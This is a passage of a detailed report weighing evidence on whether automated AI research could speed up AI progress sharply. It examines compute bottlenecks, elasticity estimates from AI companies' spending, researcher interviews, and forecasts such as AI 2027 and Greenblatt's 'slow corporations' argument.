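| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
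| Improvements after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to find new methods on | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is above 1, but the margin depends on judgement at nearly every step. Without the gains made after the main training run, the result would be about 0.8. The reduction from 4 to 3 for fixed compute is also debatable. If experiment compute had grown in step with the number of researchers, a weight of 0.5 on thinking would imply a reduction to 2, and the result would again be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden made a smaller reduction because they think the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown and that improvements made after the main training run depend less on experiments. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

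They also had to guess how much room for improvement is left. They assumed that training the first fully automated AI researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, then guessed how far human learning is from the best possible. This put the remaining room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. The largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is about a hundredfold, over three years. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

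Across many random draws of these inputs, Forethought found about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce at least ten. It found about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months. Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers.

The simulation's results depend less on compounding than one might expect. It assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A company whose research ran at six times today's speed for a year would achieve that without any acceleration. The median initial jump, to eight times today's speed, would give four years of overall progress. At the median value of r, each early doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and acceleration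 ends a sixth of the way to the limit. In this typical case, most of the progress comes from the initial jump. Compounding matters much more for the chance of ten years' progress in one.

The simulation holds compute fixed, which makes it cautious, since companies would probably keep buying chips. But it also assumes that σ is 1. With a lower σ, the jump would be smaller and the acceleration would end sooner. The 60% estimate therefore assumes that abundant thinking never reaches a hard limit, which Forethought names as an important assumption. Earlier AI systems might also use up some of the easy improvements before full automation. Davidson and Houlden tested one version with gradual automation and another in which each new model needs retraining, and got broadly similar results.

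### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop today, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs and human labour don't grow.

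They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or add about 15% more research per point.

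The best available figure for the third quantity is well below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by themselves. They think the feedback is growing, since recent models have helped research far more than early ones did.

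The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only people's own work, which is just part of what research needs. They report one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a similar share of research effort, the same gain adds only about 3% a point, and the loop would have to be five times stronger.

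The 15% threshold could also be too high, and an error in that direction could matter just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs grow at the same rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. In a METR research note (2026), the two authors who work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

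Even if the product exceeds 1, it might not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some algorithms much faster than others. Suppose two parts of a training process use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. AI can then cut the total compute by at most half. Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful. In an extreme version of their model, capability stops rising once there is too little training compute to benefit from better algorithms.

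The futurist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in a September 2026 essay on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. He calculated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point but doubts this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does research, citing OpenAI's internal records, in which its models completed only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help.

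Adjusting Cunningham and colleagues' figures for labour share gives a result at the lower end of Naam's range, so his number is plausible for the loop as it works now. The OpenAI records support it less strongly, because they show how much help AI still needs, while the strength of the loop depends on how much research output rises when the models improve. An AI system that often fails today could add a great deal to research if one further improvement let it finish whole projects alone.

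In his introduction to the essay, Smith said he was agnostic because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the answer matters, since he expects AI to become superhuman in most respects even without an explosion. He may well be right about where AI ends up, but the speed of the change still determines how long people have to prepare. The work by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a more specific reply, that the strength of the loop is not constant. A factor of five measured while people do much of the work is weak evidence about the loop after automation, when the amount of thinking would grow directly with software.

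### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models the transition between these two states. AI can become more efficient, getting more research out of each chip on tasks it can already do, or more capable, able to do a larger share of research tasks. Acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks while the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

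Each kind of improvement has its own r, and the smaller r determines whether progress accelerates. For capability, Tadepalli estimates r from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each time the length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting estimate is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. For efficiency, the estimate is only 1.07, which is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff (0.86), both measured on a logarithmic scale.

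In random draws of the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the draws only represent the spread of published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving mattered more than all the other inputs combined. One source puts growth in efficiency at 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of running models that anyone can download. Another puts it at 0.09, counting only the part of past progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Using the low figure alone would reduce the efficiency estimate from 1.07 to about 0.1.

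The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and its bottleneck is the tasks that AI cannot yet do. The 49% is therefore not evidence that a software-only loop would continue despite a shortage of experiments. If past experiment compute grew in step with research staff, adding fixed experiment compute with a weight of 0.45 would raise the threshold for efficiency from 1 to 1.8. Based on the published range, only about one draw in nine would exceed that threshold. If σ were also below 1, acceleration would end in those draws too.

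## Statistical estimates from AI companies' data

Most people who argue about compute bottlenecks have borrowed σ from manufacturing or guessed it. AI companies' own purchases offer a more direct way to estimate it. A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money will buy more computing power per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. How far it shifts depends on how well computing can replace people. From the CES formula, economists derive

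ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is still experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computing. If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company will use 1.4 times as much computing per employee when σ is 0.5, twice as much when σ is 1, and four times as much when σ is 2. With prices and quantities for enough companies and years, a researcher can plot K/H against w/r on logarithmic scales and estimate σ as the slope of the line.

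### Four companies, 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu, of MIT and Yale, made the first estimate of this kind for leading AI companies. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year.

AI companies publish few of the numbers that the formula needs, so Whitfill and Wu reconstructed most of them. Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include sales and office staff as well as researchers. They took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job adverts, salary websites, visa records and news reports. They based the price of computing on rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using in a given year.

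Data on research compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu started with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's notable models and assumed that research used a third as much. They took the one-third ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company and every year.

An error in any of these figures can distort the estimated slope only if it changes over time. If a company's headcount is always twice its research staff, for example, using headcount shifts the line but doesn't change its slope.

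### The same purchases, two answers

Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula. In the total-compute version, K is all of a company's research compute. The frontier version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs.

The same purchases can give very different values of σ depending on this choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over several years the price of computing halves relative to wages. A company doubles its staff, and the size of its training runs and its research compute both grow eightfold, so it uses four times as much research compute per employee. In the total-compute version, half the price has led to four times the use, so σ is 2. In the frontier version, each experiment has to be eight times as large, so it costs four times as much relative to wages. The company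 runs the same number of experiments with twice the staff, or half as many per employee. Four times the price has led to half the use, so σ is 0.5.

The two answers differed even more in the real data. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which indicate how much chance could have affected each estimate.

| Data or method | σ, total-compute version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
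| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in price | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

If σ is 2.58, thinking can easily replace experiments and there is no ceiling. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu interpret −0.10 as close to 0. If σ is near 0, more thinking achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments, and a software-only loop would stall immediately.

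Both estimates are less precise than the first row suggests. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the guesswork in their data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. With these larger errors, the frontier result is compatible with any σ from 0 to about 0.7, a range that barely includes the manufacturing figure Epoch AI borrowed.

In the total-compute version, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, so Whitfill and Wu are too generous in describing the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones. The lower estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1, but taken at face value it makes thinking and compute complements. The ceiling is then about 330 times today's pace if the two have equal weights, and just under 30 times if compute has two-thirds of the weight. So even the version more favourable to a software-only loop doesn't reliably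 rule out a ceiling.

### Why the frontier estimate is hard to trust

Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the total-compute version. If total compute were the right measure, adding the size of the company's training runs to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed greatly.

This would be a good test if Whitfill and Wu had measured research compute and training compute separately, but in their data research compute is always exactly a third of training compute. Holding training compute constant therefore holds research compute constant too, so only the number of staff can vary in K/H. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount barely changed with the price of labour relative to computing. That could happen for many reasons unrelated to experiments, such as a limit on how fast a company can hire. The test could therefore count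 against total compute even if total compute were what mattered. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they in effect assumed a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

The one-third figure is also doubtful. Epoch AI examined the same press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Whitfill and Wu's training figures come from a database of individual models, so they mostly cover final runs, which Epoch AI estimates used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute that year. By that estimate, the rest of the R&D compute was about nine times as large as the compute for final runs, rather than a third as large.

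An error of about 27-fold would be harmless if it were the same every year, but the ratio seems to vary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If the ratio changed as much in earlier years, then the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu hold fixed, also changed a lot.

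### What purchases can't reveal

The formula assumes that companies can buy as much computing as they want at the market price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". If chips are rationed, a company's compute per employee depends partly on what suppliers can deliver, so it is a poor guide to how well the company could replace employees with computing, or the reverse.

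Prices and purchases can also have a common cause. If researchers become better at using computing power, companies will pay them more and also give them more chips, which will make σ look higher than it is. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled work, which affect what an AI company has to pay but should not affect how its research works. The results, in the last row of the table, are close to the main ones. But for the frontier version, local wages are a fairly weak predictor of the relative prices that companies faced, scoring 9.9 on a test where statisticians usually want at least 10. No method of this kind can correct the figures for research compute.

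The data also come from a period when compute grew much faster than staff. Automation would reverse this by giving companies far more thinking per chip. The CES formula assumes that σ is the same at every ratio of labour to compute, but 27 observations of human workforces can't show whether this holds at ratios thousands of times higher than any company has had. They also can't test Davidson's argument about faster or smarter researchers, because the formula treats all employees as identical.

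Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive" a year later. Like Ho and Whitfill, they want AI companies to run randomised tests. To make these cheaper, they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. This would also measure the kind of labour a self-improvement loop would use.

The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could help set the weights on the two inputs but would be little help in estimating σ, because doubling the researchers has nearly the same effect whether σ is 0.5 or 1. Asking about a hundred times the researchers would be more useful. With equal weights, progress would be about 2 times as great if σ is 0.5 and about 10 times as great if σ is 1. However, managers would have no experience on which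 to base their answers.

### The compute behind past advances

Whether to count total compute or near-frontier experiments depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the biggest models. Published research provides some evidence that doesn't rely on company accounts. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 advances that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining the downloadable models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) For each advance, the paper totals the compute used in all the experiments described in the original publication.

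Many of the advances took little computation to develop. All the models in the Transformer paper were trained on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 calculations. That is roughly a three-hundredth of what Gundlach and colleagues treat as typical for training a single notable model in 2023. Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computation, because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, was tested on hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

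Barnett studied whether governments could slow AI research by capping compute. He found that a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would still have allowed about half of the advances he examined, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

The trend is less encouraging for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Excluding advances that needed almost no computation, the compute behind each advance grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Cheaper chips can't explain all of this growth, since the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical advance in 2028 will take around 10^24 calculations and 1,000 H100s. That many calculations would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

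Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute used to train notable models. So experiments have grown, but more slowly than the models they are meant to improve, which fits neither of Whitfill and Wu's versions. In the total-compute version, useful experiments don't have to grow with the biggest models, while in the frontier version they grow at the same rate. If research compute also rose 4.1-fold a year while the compute needed for a useful experiment rose 2.5-fold, a company could run about 1.6 times as many useful experiments each year as the year before.

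That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Researchers tend to use the chips they have, so the growth in Barnett's figures may exaggerate how much compute they needed. But he could count only the experiments in the paper that introduced each advance, so his totals leave out failed attempts, the earlier research behind an idea, and most of the later tests that confirmed it in larger models. He also had no access to the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which work at the largest scale.

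### When small results carry over

Small experiments are useful only if their results still hold in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found encouraging evidence that they do, except for the two major advances that depend on scale. They took a modern Transformer, reversed four improvements made since 2017, and trained both versions at a range of sizes. The modern version's advantage was nearly the same at every size, so a team with a few chips could have measured it accurately.

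Such improvements add up to fairly little. Together, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so researchers who test ideas separately will overestimate their combined effect. Including published estimates for the changes that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test raises the total to about 76 times. They contrast this with the 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 that they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of past models.

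That study found little sign that new methods help large models more than small ones. When its formula allowed for such a difference, the estimated effect was close to zero. If this is right, researchers can trust small-scale tests. But compute grew over time in the historical data, so it is hard to tell whether a model did better because its methods were newer or because larger models benefit more from the same methods. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by training different designs at the same sizes, though they then had to extrapolate. They also found very little research on how best to scale up LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Their experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with model size, but much weaker evidence of how large those gains become.

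An advance whose benefit depends on scale can still show up in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 computing budgets, so its inventors could see on a single machine that it was better. The improved rule for dividing compute between model size and training data showed little benefit in small tests.

If most future advances resemble the Transformer, researchers can find them with small experiments, and total compute is the better measure. But researchers will need runs close to full size if most advances resemble the rule for dividing compute, and the frontier version is then more relevant, whatever its correct value of σ.

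Whitfill and Wu's frontier model also includes a number, x, for how far researchers can extrapolate. If a run at a thousandth of full size is enough to predict the full result, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant, it doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if AI researchers learned to use runs a tenth as large as people need, the same chips would provide ten times as many useful experiments. Better thinking would then replace compute in a way that couldn't be detected in data on human researchers. This would work only until the runs became too small for researchers to tell good ideas from bad ones.

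Gains that grow with model size also make it harder to measure software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design, a mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer at every size. The series includes no new discoveries, so the apparent progress comes from spending more on compute and would stop in a software-only loop.

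### How companies divide their spending

A company that minimises its costs spends on each input until an extra dollar would produce the same amount of research whichever input it bought. Under that assumption, compute's share of research spending equals its weight in the CES formula. The share therefore affects the height of any ceiling, but σ cannot be estimated from the share at a single point in time.

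*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives Epoch AI's newest breakdown of R&D compute. It adds two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs from the compute used to train each released model, chip rental prices, and assumptions about how efficiently the chips were used.

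| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% without them. The remaining compute covers unreleased models and synthetic data (training material generated by AI models) as well as experiments. Final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle less often during final runs than during experiments.

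Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share of R&D compute for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If even followers have to spend most of their R&D compute on other work, published ideas may not save them much testing.

The split between compute and staff is less certain. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute makes up 67% of research spending may already be too low. Epoch AI (2026) put OpenAI's staff costs at about $1 billion for August to December 2025, based on headcounts, reports of stock compensation and visa filings. Five months of the $9 billion projected for R&D compute that year would be $3.75 billion, nearly 80% of the combined total. If compute has that weight, a σ of 0.83 would cap the pace of research at about three times today's,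 compared with 32 times if compute and staff were weighted equally. The comparison is rough because the staff costs include people who do no research and the compute figure assumes that OpenAI spent evenly through the year.

Anthropic's prospectus gives newer figures but divides them differently. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, made up $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion compute bill went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. The prospectus doesn't separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs.

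Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, so the total combines compute for testing ideas with compute for running AI that does some of the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data from any company on how much it spends running AI for research. Whitfill and Wu could ignore this spending because they assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. Anyone who repeated their study with 2026 data would have to separate the two uses, or they would count compute for running AI researchers as compute for experiments.

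## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Company records come from a time when thinking was scarce, so they can't show how research would go with hundreds of times more of it. Some researchers and forecasters have tried to imagine this. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees had to suppose that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company. The copies would have the same skills as the employee but think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips so that they didn't compete with experiments for compute.

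The researchers then estimated how long this company would need for progress that would normally take years.

| Researcher | 3 years' progress | 10 years' progress | Other spans | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4–5 years | 30 years' in 10 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | | | 5 years' in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | | | 60 years' in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.3 years | 3–4 years | | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | 1 year | 1–2 years | | 3–10 |

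Forethought summarises the five researchers' estimates as 2 to 20 times today's pace and says that they were very uncertain. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour makes research about 2 times faster if σ is 0.5 and about 20 times faster if σ is 0.93. The researchers, who have direct experience of the work, therefore disagree almost as much as the published estimates do.

The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months and the next seven years' worth to take about three more years, so the pace would drop from ten times today's to about twice today's. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the pace to rise. The question could account for part of the drop researcher 4 expected, because ten years of ordinary progress includes ten years of growth in compute, and a company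 that made the same progress in three years would have far fewer chips than it would after ten.

### Where the five researchers disagreed

Most of the five named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queued for chips, so abundant labour wouldn't speed up research enormously. Another could list many possible improvements to model design, data selection and the training algorithm, but said that testing them would still take compute. Some methods also fail in small-scale tests. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

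The researchers disagreed much more about how far extra thinking could make up for scarce chips. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental work ten times faster, while researcher 1 expected a gain of 5%. Researcher 3 guessed that allocating chips and staff better would bring a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, but researcher 4 said it "doesn't matter very much". One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case better choices would help a lot.

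The detailed guesses don't always fit the totals. Researcher 5 expected gains of only 5% to 20% from each of four sources, such as fewer bugs and better design, which multiply to a total gain of about 1.5 times. Without other gains for experiments, the overall pace could triple only if experiments take up at most half of research time today. If they take up more, the researcher must have been counting on something outside the four categories, such as better ideas.

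Forethought interviewed only five people, whom it found through its interviewers' professional networks. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. The interviews date from March 2024, before AI agents did much of the coding at these companies. The scenario may also have influenced the answers, because it multiplied labour but not compute, which made compute the natural bottleneck to name. One interviewee said a software-only explosion "just sounds terrifying" and was therefore glad to hear that others saw compute as a limit.

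People who train models know which steps delay their work, so their complaints about chips are good evidence that compute is a serious candidate for the binding constraint. But none of them had seen a company's labour grow 900-fold while its compute stayed on trend. They extrapolated their speed-up estimates from experience of ordinary work, so those estimates deserve much less trust than the limits they identify.

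### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), written mainly by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland, tries to clarify what a huge increase in labour would do by considering a huge decrease. Few people have a feel for the effects of such an increase, but they may find a decrease easier to imagine. Greenblatt describes three companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

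| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading company | Similar to a leading company that has hired fast | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Relative to their thinking, the chips run 50 times slower, which is why the table lists so few chips for them.

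Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he infers that automation should make progress at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but that automation would help little, would need to explain why the two steps differ.

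Under the CES formula, it can be consistent to expect both that SlowCorp would fail and that AutomatedCorp would disappoint. To allow for duplicated work, Greenblatt counts both SlowCorp's fivefold cut in staff and AutomatedCorp's 50-fold rise as a factor of about three. Including the 50-fold change in speed but ignoring quality, labour changes about 150-fold in each direction. If σ is 1 and the inputs have equal weights, research becomes 12 times slower or 12 times faster, close to Greenblatt's minimum. If σ is instead about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4), losing the labour makes research 36 times slower, but gaining it makes research only 4 times faster.

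Greenblatt anticipates this objection and illustrates it with farming. A field with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but 100 times more water hardly helps. He doubts that AI research is like this, given how much its compute has already grown. He also imagines aliens with as many chips as we have, whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours and no better than our median. Hiring us would do for them what automating AI research would do for us. Unless we have evidence that we differ from the aliens in some relevant way, he argues, we should expect researchers who surpass us by a similar margin to help us as much as we would help the aliens.

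Research spending at leading companies gives some evidence of a difference, since compute already takes about two-thirds or more of it. If labour and compute are complements, a company would spend a high share on compute once labour was plentiful relative to chips, and the aliens would spend a lower share. This evidence is weak, partly because, as Greenblatt notes, companies can't simply pay more to get much faster or better researchers.

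A commenter objected to the point about past growth in compute, arguing that the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Greenblatt replied that AI researchers could plan for a final training run of 10^25 calculations, perhaps a thousand times smaller than the company could run, and do many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice the equivalent of a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought the plan plausible, but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to tool use or reasoning models, since models that small may not be smart enough to show whether such a method works.

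Another commenter questioned the description of SlowCorp. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week, which is shorter than an ordinary training run. Much of its trouble comes from using methods developed for a very different mix of labour and compute. A SlowCorp that had always had few, slow researchers would have automated more of its testing and found ways to train a model in a day. Only the harm from scarce labour, not the harm from unsuitable methods, implies a corresponding gain for AutomatedCorp. This objection seems to deserve the most weight, because Greenblatt's tenfold figure depends entirely on how badly we imagine SlowCorp doing.

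A commenter also objected that a thousand research groups might duplicate each other's work, finding the same 20 insights 50 times over, but still expected a tenfold speed-up. Greenblatt answered that even with the harshest penalty he had heard of, 50 times as many workers would be worth a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the 50-fold gain that AutomatedCorp already has.

### AI 2027's multipliers

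A 20-fold speed-up is much smaller than those in AI 2027, a scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. They estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or more compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speed of research once AI reaches it | Time to the next milestone for people alone |
|---|---|---|
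| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 times | |

Even if the speed rose only when AI reached each new milestone, the 117 years of human work would take less than two years. This result depends heavily on the speed-up having no ceiling. If scarce compute capped it at 32 times, the same work would take about four years. With a cap of 5.7 times, the figure derived from manufacturing data, it would take about 21 years.

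*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a LessWrong post, makes the best-known case against these multipliers. Its author calls the forecast thorough but argues that such speeds are possible only if AI speeds up nearly every part of AI research, which includes cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs as well as designing and analysing experiments. In the comments, the author supposes that the research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

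AI 2027 had already replied to a simpler form of this argument. It described an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no faster than people at running them. It argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because better choices would make each experiment more useful. The critic answered that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire late, and that not every slow step has such a workaround.

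Greenblatt replied in the comments that AI 2027 defines its superhuman AI researcher milestone as an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and in many copies. No step of its work would therefore run at human speed, except when it has to wait for something other than thought. If AI is only as good as people at the critic's ten activities but does them 30 times as fast, the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute. He argued that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running a thousand times faster, would surely speed up mathematics more than a thousandfold, however varied the work. He concluded that an objection to the multipliers for AI research has to be about compute.

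In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepted that, under the broad definitions, Amdahl's law no longer limits the thinking once AI reaches a milestone, though these definitions also make the milestones harder to reach. The critic's original objection had been about bottlenecks within cognitive labour. The remaining doubts were about progress on messy tasks that are hard to grade, and about whether AI could deliver such speed-ups with nearly fixed supplies of compute, real-world data and human experts.

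For research to speed up 2,000 times, no more than about four and a half hours of each year it takes today could stay at the old speed, so those inputs can cause almost no delay. Greenblatt thinks better judgement and flawless execution could make experiments on a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasons that the best employee at an AI company probably uses compute ten times as well as the median one, so an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would use it 100 times as well as that employee. This assumes that greater skill keeps improving the use of compute at the same rate far beyond any human example, which nobody has tested. It also requires that today's best researchers get less than 1% of the value they could from their chips. Greenblatt considers AI 2027's multipliers too high, though he thinks its estimates of the human working time are somewhat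 too long.

### The warning of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The researchers don't claim that an intelligence explosion will happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Axios, lists three things the researchers say could slow or prevent one: limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of fully automating research, and diminishing returns. A GovAI summary cites "preliminary evidence" that the feedback loop could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard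 to automate. Its examples don't include hardware, the only outside input among the three.

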